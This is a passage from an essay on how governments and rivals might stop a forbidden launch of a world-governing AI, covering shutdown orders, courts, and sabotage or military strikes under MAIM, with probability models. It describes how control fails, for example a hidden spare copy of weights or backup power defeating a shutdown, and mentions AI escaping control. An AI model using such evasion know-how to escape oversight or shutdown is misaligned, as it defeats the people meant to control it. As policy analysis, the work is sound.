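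The June order was quick for a government but slow compared with a launch. Lutnick's letter arrived on a Friday evening, three days after Anthropic released the models, even though Anthropic had announced the release publicly. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. By then, a 72-hour launch that began when the letter arrived would have been over or nearly over.

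The times below are invented. They compare officials who have to improvise with officials who have a suitable statute, a list of contacts, a rehearsed plan and a standing court order. A judge issued the order when the reviewers refused the launch, and it bars anyone who has been told of it from running the model.

| Step | Improvised | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Check the report of a launch | 24 hours | 4 hours |
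| Find a legal basis and sign an order | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Obtain a judge's approval | 12 hours | Already given |
| Reach the suppliers and sites, and shut them down | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Total after the first report | 72 hours | 12 hours |

The prepared response succeeds if an employee reports the launch within 60 hours of its start, while the improvised one fails even if the report is immediate. Most of the difference comes from settling the legal questions in advance. Congress could do this in a few months if it wanted to, and it requires no new technology.

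Even the prepared response has weak points. Six hours is plausible for telephoning four cloud companies that have practised the shutdown and intend to obey, but optimistic if the builder owns the buildings, locks the doors and employs its own guards. If one of the four sites were in another country, an American judge could threaten the company's staff and property in the United States, but would depend on the local police to enter the building.

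The standing order would be most useful before any launch began. As soon as the reviewers refused to approve the launch, suppliers could remove the model from their machines and officials could post guards at the sites. The builder would then have to break the law in several visible ways to launch.

### Political misuse and the courts

A government that can stop a dangerous launch can also use that power against its opponents. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* objects that a president could secretly give one party early access to the best models before an election. He could also hold back one company's model while approving the model of a rival his family had invested in.

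The history of the June order is a reason to take this worry seriously. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply-chain risk, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the new restrictions. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order before Lutnick sent it, and said none had to.

Secrecy about the reasons for an order could also make companies less forthcoming. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) notes that the government never published what triggered the order or what finally satisfied it. If companies that cooperate and disclose weaknesses have their models recalled, they may cooperate and disclose less. Reviewers of a world-governing AI would depend heavily on what the builder and its staff chose to show them, so an arbitrary veto could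 leave them knowing less about the next model.

Most critics of the order want to improve the government's power rather than abolish it. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had, but its author had supported every serious attempt to make AI oversight reviewable. An article in War on the Rocks argues that companies can capture officials more easily without a proper institution, because the companies' private, unchecked claims then determine what happens. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

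These are good safeguards for ordinary products, though two of them need changing for a launch. A congressional override would let a majority force an irreversible launch, perhaps just before an election it expected to lose. Congress could still repeal the veto by passing a new law, which ought to be hard enough to do in a hurry.

The other difficulty is judicial review, because judges often suspend a government order while they decide whether it is lawful. If a judge suspended a launch ban, the builder could launch immediately, and a later ruling for the government would come too late. Barring all judicial review would be nearly as bad, since reviewers with a veto could then block a good launch for years out of spite or timidity without having to justify themselves.

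A statute could keep the ban in force during the case and give the court a short deadline, perhaps 30 days, with closed hearings for classified evidence. A builder that had been wrongly refused would lose a month. If it claimed that a more dangerous rival would launch within that month, the court could hear the claim within a day and order the rival stopped too. Bans on ordinary products don't need to stay in force during a case. A judge could have put Fable 5 back on sale, for example, because Anthropic could have withdrawn it again.

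Congress could also make the power less useful to a president by keeping it narrow. The reviewers could refuse only the launch of a world-governing AI, so they could not demand changes to a chatbot's political opinions or choose who got early access to it. Every builder would need their approval, and the president could not grant it in their place. This protection is weak if the president can replace the reviewers with more obliging ones. It is even weaker if the government is the builder, because the marshals who would enforce a refusal work for the same president.

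## Sabotage and military force

No court can stop a builder that is a government or has a government's protection, because the police who would enforce the ruling would be protecting the project instead. Other governments are then the only outsiders with any power over the launch. They can spy on the project, sabotage it, cut off its supplies or bomb it.

The best-known account of how they might use that power is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed it as a standoff similar to nuclear mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

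### The argument for MAIM

A state that alone possessed superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, might invent weapons that disabled its rivals' nuclear forces. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Because either outcome would harm rival states, Hendrycks and colleagues predict that these rivals "will act to disable threatening AI projects" before the AI is ready. Promises of good behaviour would hardly help. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark that Russia would not be reassured if America said its superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes.

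The rivals would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and then covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. They would then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the builder a chance to back down before the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to make this standoff less dangerous. Governments would tell one another which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and learn to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Inspections would gradually replace spying. States would also avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that rivals could no longer attack them. This last measure conflicts with protecting the weights from theft, because the guards and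 sealed rooms that keep out thieves also keep out saboteurs.

Launching a world-governing AI on one state's behalf would be about as clear a bid for dominance as a state could make, so MAIM ought to apply to it. But MAIM would not enforce the reviewers' decision as such, because each state able to sabotage the project would hold its own veto and could use it against a launch the reviewers had approved. The most pessimistic of these states would then decide, as the unilateralist's curse predicts.

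### Deterring a launch and halting one

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. Tan compares it with the AI race by working out when a nuclear first strike would pay. If $V$ is the prize, $I$ the cost of attacking, $D$ the damage from retaliation, and $\pi$ the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can reply, the attacker gains only if

$$V > \frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

If an attack has a cost of 10 and retaliation would do damage of 1,000, an attacker with an even chance of disarming the enemy needs a prize worth more than 1,020. With a 10 per cent chance, it needs one worth more than 9,100. Submarines that can survive a first strike therefore deter attack by lowering $\pi$, the chance of disarming the enemy. Retaliation doesn't deter a launch in the same way, because in Tan's model the winner dominates everyone else so completely that nobody can strike back.

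In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney make a similar comparison and list seven features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks or may lack, including a retaliatory force that can survive a first strike and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard. They argue that rivals need no second strike because MAIM depends on sabotaging the project before it succeeds, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a builder even if it would never learn who was responsible.

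The answer is good on retaliation but less convincing on attribution, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to be a signal to the builder that a rival is alarmed and ready to go further. The builder won't receive that signal if it can't tell a foreign attack from a fault in its cooling system.

Wrecking the project may also fail to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from RAND, pointed out that a state which obeys the threat loses its AI programme, and so does a state which defies it and suffers the attack. It might as well try. To change its mind, the rivals have to add a punishment. Let $s$ be the chance that they stop the launch, $p$ the builder's confidence that the AI would succeed if nobody interfered, $G$ the prize, and $L$ the extra punishment after a launch that they stopped. The builder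 holds back if

$$sL > (1-s)\,pG.$$

For a builder that is 90 per cent confident, the punishment has to exceed these shares of the prize:

| Chance that rivals stop the launch | Punishment needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% of the prize |
| 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 810% |

The less reliably states can sabotage a launch, the more severe the threat they need to deter it, from a modest penalty up to the builder's ruin. States, unlike courts, can threaten ruin, but that would mean threatening a war that might ruin them too.

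David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who helped write its draft agreement on superintelligence, reached much the same conclusion with a different argument. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives his own views and not the institute's, he argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without ensuring its failure, and that delay is a weak threat to a state that hopes to rule the world or fears that someone else will. To deter such a state, the threat would have to extend to targets outside AI, which would make war much more likely.

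Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. It might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. And if it fortified itself and rejected every demand for inspections, other states would at least know what it intended. All three benefits come over months or years, and none helps once a finished AI has begun to act.

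After a successful launch, there may be no government left to punish the builder. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests that states publicly agree to punish any defector by more than it gained. The agreement would also include instructions for a future superintelligence on how to remedy a defection, so the AI itself might impose the penalty. This could worry a builder unsure of what its AI would value, but a builder confident that the AI would serve it would expect the AI to ignore the agreement.

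Threats work on leaders who haven't yet ordered a launch, but halting one under way means stopping machines, which would be hard even for a government acting on its own territory. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues studied how American authorities could cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operator's control, and concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that officials could not do it both quickly and lawfully. Finding the hardware might be difficult, and in two recent incidents backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. A foreign attacker would worry less about American law, but would also have to deal with backup power and would have more trouble finding the hardware.

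### Where to draw the line

Anyone threatening the builder has to specify what the builder must not do. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "intelligence recursion" as one such prohibited activity, in which a large fleet of AIs designs its successors with no people involved. Abecassis objects that a builder can approach this in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. AI already helps AI researchers, and each new model helps a little more. By the time the researchers are clearly unnecessary, the builder may be close to winning.

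Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a line can be vague and still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, and nobody has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. Many laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja would start with a rough line and make it clearer through continuing talks.

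But the cyberattack example works partly because everyone would notice a blackout. A rival's internal research project might cross even a precise line without outsiders noticing.

A pre-launch veto would provide a clearer line, because launching a model that reviewers have refused is a single act rather than a gradual process. But that act is nearly invisible from outside. Missiles were easier to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical outside, by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that reveals what an AI will do.

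MAIM's proponents hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to admit inspectors. Abecassis considers this circular, because rivals would need the inspectors to know when to carry out the threat. Rivals could avoid this problem by threatening something else, perhaps trade or an unrelated industry, if the builder refused to admit inspectors. States usually resist such blackmail, but might resist less if every major builder had to admit inspectors at the same time.

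Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which satellites and customs officers can watch for. This would forbid a great deal of harmless computing, and governments would have to care enough about a future AI to threaten each other over chips.

### Whether rivals would notice in time

Governments have often misjudged each other's AI programmes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than comparable American ones, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. Jason Ross Arnold uses this case in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) to argue that counting chips and data centres is not enough. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter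 as much, and spies can't photograph them from orbit. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, so the criticism appeared in his own magazine.)

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. If American analysts mistook a Chinese cloud-computing scheme for a bid for superintelligence, the United States might attack a harmless project. If they missed a real breakthrough, China might win before they understood what had happened. Deliberate deception makes both mistakes more likely, since a state that fears sabotage has a strong incentive to appear further behind than it is.

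Even rare false alarms add up. Suppose that two rivals watch each other, and that each has a 1 per cent chance in any given week of mistaking ordinary work for a launch. The chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm within a year is

$$1-0.99^{104} \approx 65\%.$$

Officials would dismiss most such alarms after a second look, but AI Frontiers warns that they may feel they have no time for one. Each government knows that the other might attack on suspicion, which gives it a reason to attack first.

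Whether sabotage or force could work depends heavily on how quickly the danger develops. Abecassis says a recursion might be too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. They may well be right about how long it takes to make the AI, but the hypothetical builder has already made it and needs 72 hours to launch it.

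Governments seldom decide to risk war that quickly. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a blockade six days later, which would have been enough time for two launches. Climbing the escalation ladder is also slow. If rivals noticed the launch at once and spent a day on each rung above espionage to see whether the builder backed down, they would reach the top just as the AI became unstoppable. If they noticed a day late, they would only have reached strikes on data centres by then. To be sure of acting in time, they would have to start by bombing and skip the warnings that were supposed to keep the contest under control.

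An attack also takes time. American bombers needed about 18 hours to fly from Missouri to Iran in June 2025, and planners had been studying one of the targets since 2009. If a spy reported the launch after 24 hours and the bombers needed 18, a government would have 30 hours left to decide whether to believe the spy and risk war. Ballistic missiles would arrive within about half an hour, but a nuclear-armed builder that saw them coming couldn't tell whether they carried nuclear warheads.

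### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun to operate. Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb. Its defenders say that it closed off Iraq's plutonium route to a bomb and that Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Richard Betts found no evidence of a delay and thought the attack might have sped up Iraq's programme. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the programme, concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without much commitment, and that the bombing prompted Saddam Hussein to start a determined, secret effort to enrich uranium.

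Iraq's nuclear programme employed thousands of people, and foreign intelligence services missed most of it. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the 1991 Gulf War began, but inspectors later found more than twenty. The inspectors, who could enter buildings, did far more than the bombers to end the programme.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to Abecassis's essay, it probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. American officials reportedly believed that it and related efforts had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Some outside analysts thought the effect was small, since Iran replaced the broken machines and its output of enriched uranium continued to rise. Iran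 did this openly, under international inspection. But it had also been building a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, which it declared only in September 2009 after Western intelligence services had found it.

In June 2025, after nine days of Israeli attacks, American bombers struck nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment facilities. A leaked early assessment from the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months. In July, the Pentagon's spokesman said it was one to two years, probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

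Before the attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, in containers small enough to move by car. After the attacks, it suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. At the end of 2025 the agency's inspectors still couldn't verify where the uranium was, so they couldn't rule out secret work with it.

All three attacks hit their targets, but experts' estimates of the delay each one caused differed by years. The strikes also gave the owners a reason to hide what they had left. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to stop an AI project by force, because a weights file is much easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium and, unlike the uranium, needs no further processing.

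Delay is still useful, because a state that loses a year may change its leaders or its policy, and its rivals may use the year to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme, and they hope only to hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states can build a more verifiable arrangement. By that standard, an attack that gained two years could be a success, but it would have to come while the builder still had years of work to do.

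### Four sites and a spare copy

Suppose that the invented builder is now a state, and that its rivals attack its four sites during the 72 hours. If each attack independently has a 90 per cent chance of working in time, the chance of stopping all four is the same 66 per cent as with the four cloud companies. Now suppose that the builder has also put a copy of the weights and sixteen chips in an ordinary office. If the rivals have a 10 per cent chance of finding the office in time, their chance of stopping the launch drops to

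$$0.9^4 \times 0.1 \approx 6.6\%.$$

For about $900,000 worth of hardware, the builder has made a military attack ten times less likely to work.

Partial damage achieves even less. Stuxnet disabled 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could reach. If sabotage disabled the same share of the builder's chips, the remaining 89,000 could still run more than 5,500 copies of the AI.

Destroying the four sites would still reduce the builder from 6,250 copies of its AI to one. If the builder had counted on thousands of copies working together, the remaining copy might be slow enough for people to find and switch off. The attack would also prevent the builder from training a better model until it had replaced its chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. But the strike might kill the engineers who knew how to shut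 the AI down. Similarly, if covert sabotage damaged the model without disabling it, the builder might launch an AI whose goals nobody had examined.

Force would be far more effective before the model was finished than after. A builder that lost all four sites halfway through training would keep its last checkpoint but have nowhere to continue training, since sixteen chips would be too few. Rivals could see the sites from space and would have weeks to act. But they would be attacking a builder that hadn't yet broken any promise about a launch, which makes the decision much harder politically.

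Stealing the model weakens a launch veto, because it leaves two states able to launch the refused AI instead of one. In the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM counts theft of the weights as arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the leader and its rivals. The narrower gap may reassure a government afraid of domination, but it doesn't help enforce the veto.

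### Whether a government would attack

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would carry out a threat of sabotage or military force. People regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. The attacker would also have to fear retaliation. The first Trump administration said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

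American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, even though China didn't yet have a bomb. Iraq, attacked in 1981, and Iran, attacked in 2025, had no nuclear weapons either. Iran answered the American strikes by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed within a day or so. An attacker could not count on so mild a response from a nuclear power.

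According to Hendrycks and Khoja, opinion will change once officials understand what a superintelligence could do. They see an attempt at total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. Governments have not always accepted such claims of self-defence. In 1981 the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. But a government that believed it would soon lose its independence permanently might care little about a resolution.

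In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND commentators, writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to any plan for stopping a superpower's whole AI industry, but a weaker one to a plan for stopping a single builder with four known sites. Conventional weapons might destroy those sites, but the rivals would need to know that there were only four.

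In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Cuba, and think a government might do so again if a rival's AIs were clearly improving themselves very quickly. A threat of force is therefore most believable when the danger is obvious, but a launch inside a data centre may not be obvious to anyone.

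In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash compared three scenarios for preventive attacks. They put the probability of war low in absolute terms, but found that a state was relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent someone else's. If so, the builder may be the one that attacks, perhaps targeting a rival whose launch it fears or the states trying to enforce a veto.

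Mazarr finds that neither the United States nor China seems to think in MAIM's terms. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues also see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. But they quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. Such statements could persuade a worried rival that the bid for dominance has begun.

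Obedience also has to be safe. Take a builder that is 90 per cent confident in its AI and faces rivals with a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. The prize is 100 and the punishment 20. Launching then has an expected value of

$$0.1\times0.9\times100-0.9\times20=-9,$$

so the builder does better to obey, provided that its rivals then leave it alone. If it thinks they have an even chance of attacking and punishing it anyway, through error or malice, obeying costs it 10 and launching becomes the better choice. False alarms therefore do double damage, since they start needless conflicts and also teach builders that restraint doesn't protect them.

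### Weighing a war against a launch

Several RAND researchers would rather make attacks pointless than threaten them. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, while each hides, disperses and hardens its own systems. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor resilience, so that a country could survive a rival's advances without having to prevent them.

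Mazarr's case depends on his expectation that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment that lets one country dominate the rest. In that case, threatening war over a sudden leap would be reckless. But if he is wrong, his measures would make a launch harder to stop, because a builder planning to defy a veto would want its AI programme dispersed and hardened.

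Mazarr thinks MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also points out that a state could escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before anyone attacked, so the threat might make it hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja say critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that without agreed red lines, inspections or an escalation ladder, frightened states would still consider sabotage and would understand each other less.

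*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) formally models the American-Chinese AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. In the model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. When the model includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of an AI, cooperation against the spread of dangerous systems becomes possible.

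In tabletop exercises that Abecassis saw, where people play the parts of governments, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. He had not yet seen even unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes halt AI development in an exercise. A few games are weak evidence, but they suggest that states might accept sabotage as routine, as they accept spying.

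Suppose that a forbidden launch is under way all the same, and a government has to decide whether to bomb. Let $c$ be the chance that the launch ends in catastrophe, $s$ the chance that an attack stops it, and $w$ the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war. If the catastrophe would be twice as bad as the war, attacking does less expected harm than waiting only if

$$w < 2sc.$$

If the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent, and an attack on four known sites with no hidden copy has a 66 per cent chance of working, the government could accept a risk of war of up to 39 per cent. If there is a spare copy in an office, that limit falls to about 4 per cent. The same attack could therefore be a defensible gamble or a terrible one, depending on hardware the government doesn't know about.

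People will disagree about the other numbers too. Someone who thinks the AI would end humanity, and who counts the future generations lost, may regard the catastrophe as thousands of times worse than a war and accept almost any risk to prevent it. That reasoning would also justify attacking on very weak evidence, and the rival government could use it to justify an attack of its own. Someone who doubts the AI could end humanity sees a government about to risk hundreds of millions of lives over a computer program. When the builder has nuclear weapons and there are only hours to decide, the doubter's caution seems the better guide unless several independent sources confirm both the launch and the location of every copy.

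Yudkowsky's Last Judge could say "No" freely because a refusal was supposed to leave humanity no worse off. But reviewers who knew that a refusal might lead to the bombing of a nuclear power would be under great pressure to approve the launch. Governments could relieve some of that pressure by stating in advance that they would respond to the builder's actions and never to the refusal alone, and by promising not to attack a builder as long as inspectors could confirm that the refused model stayed where it was.
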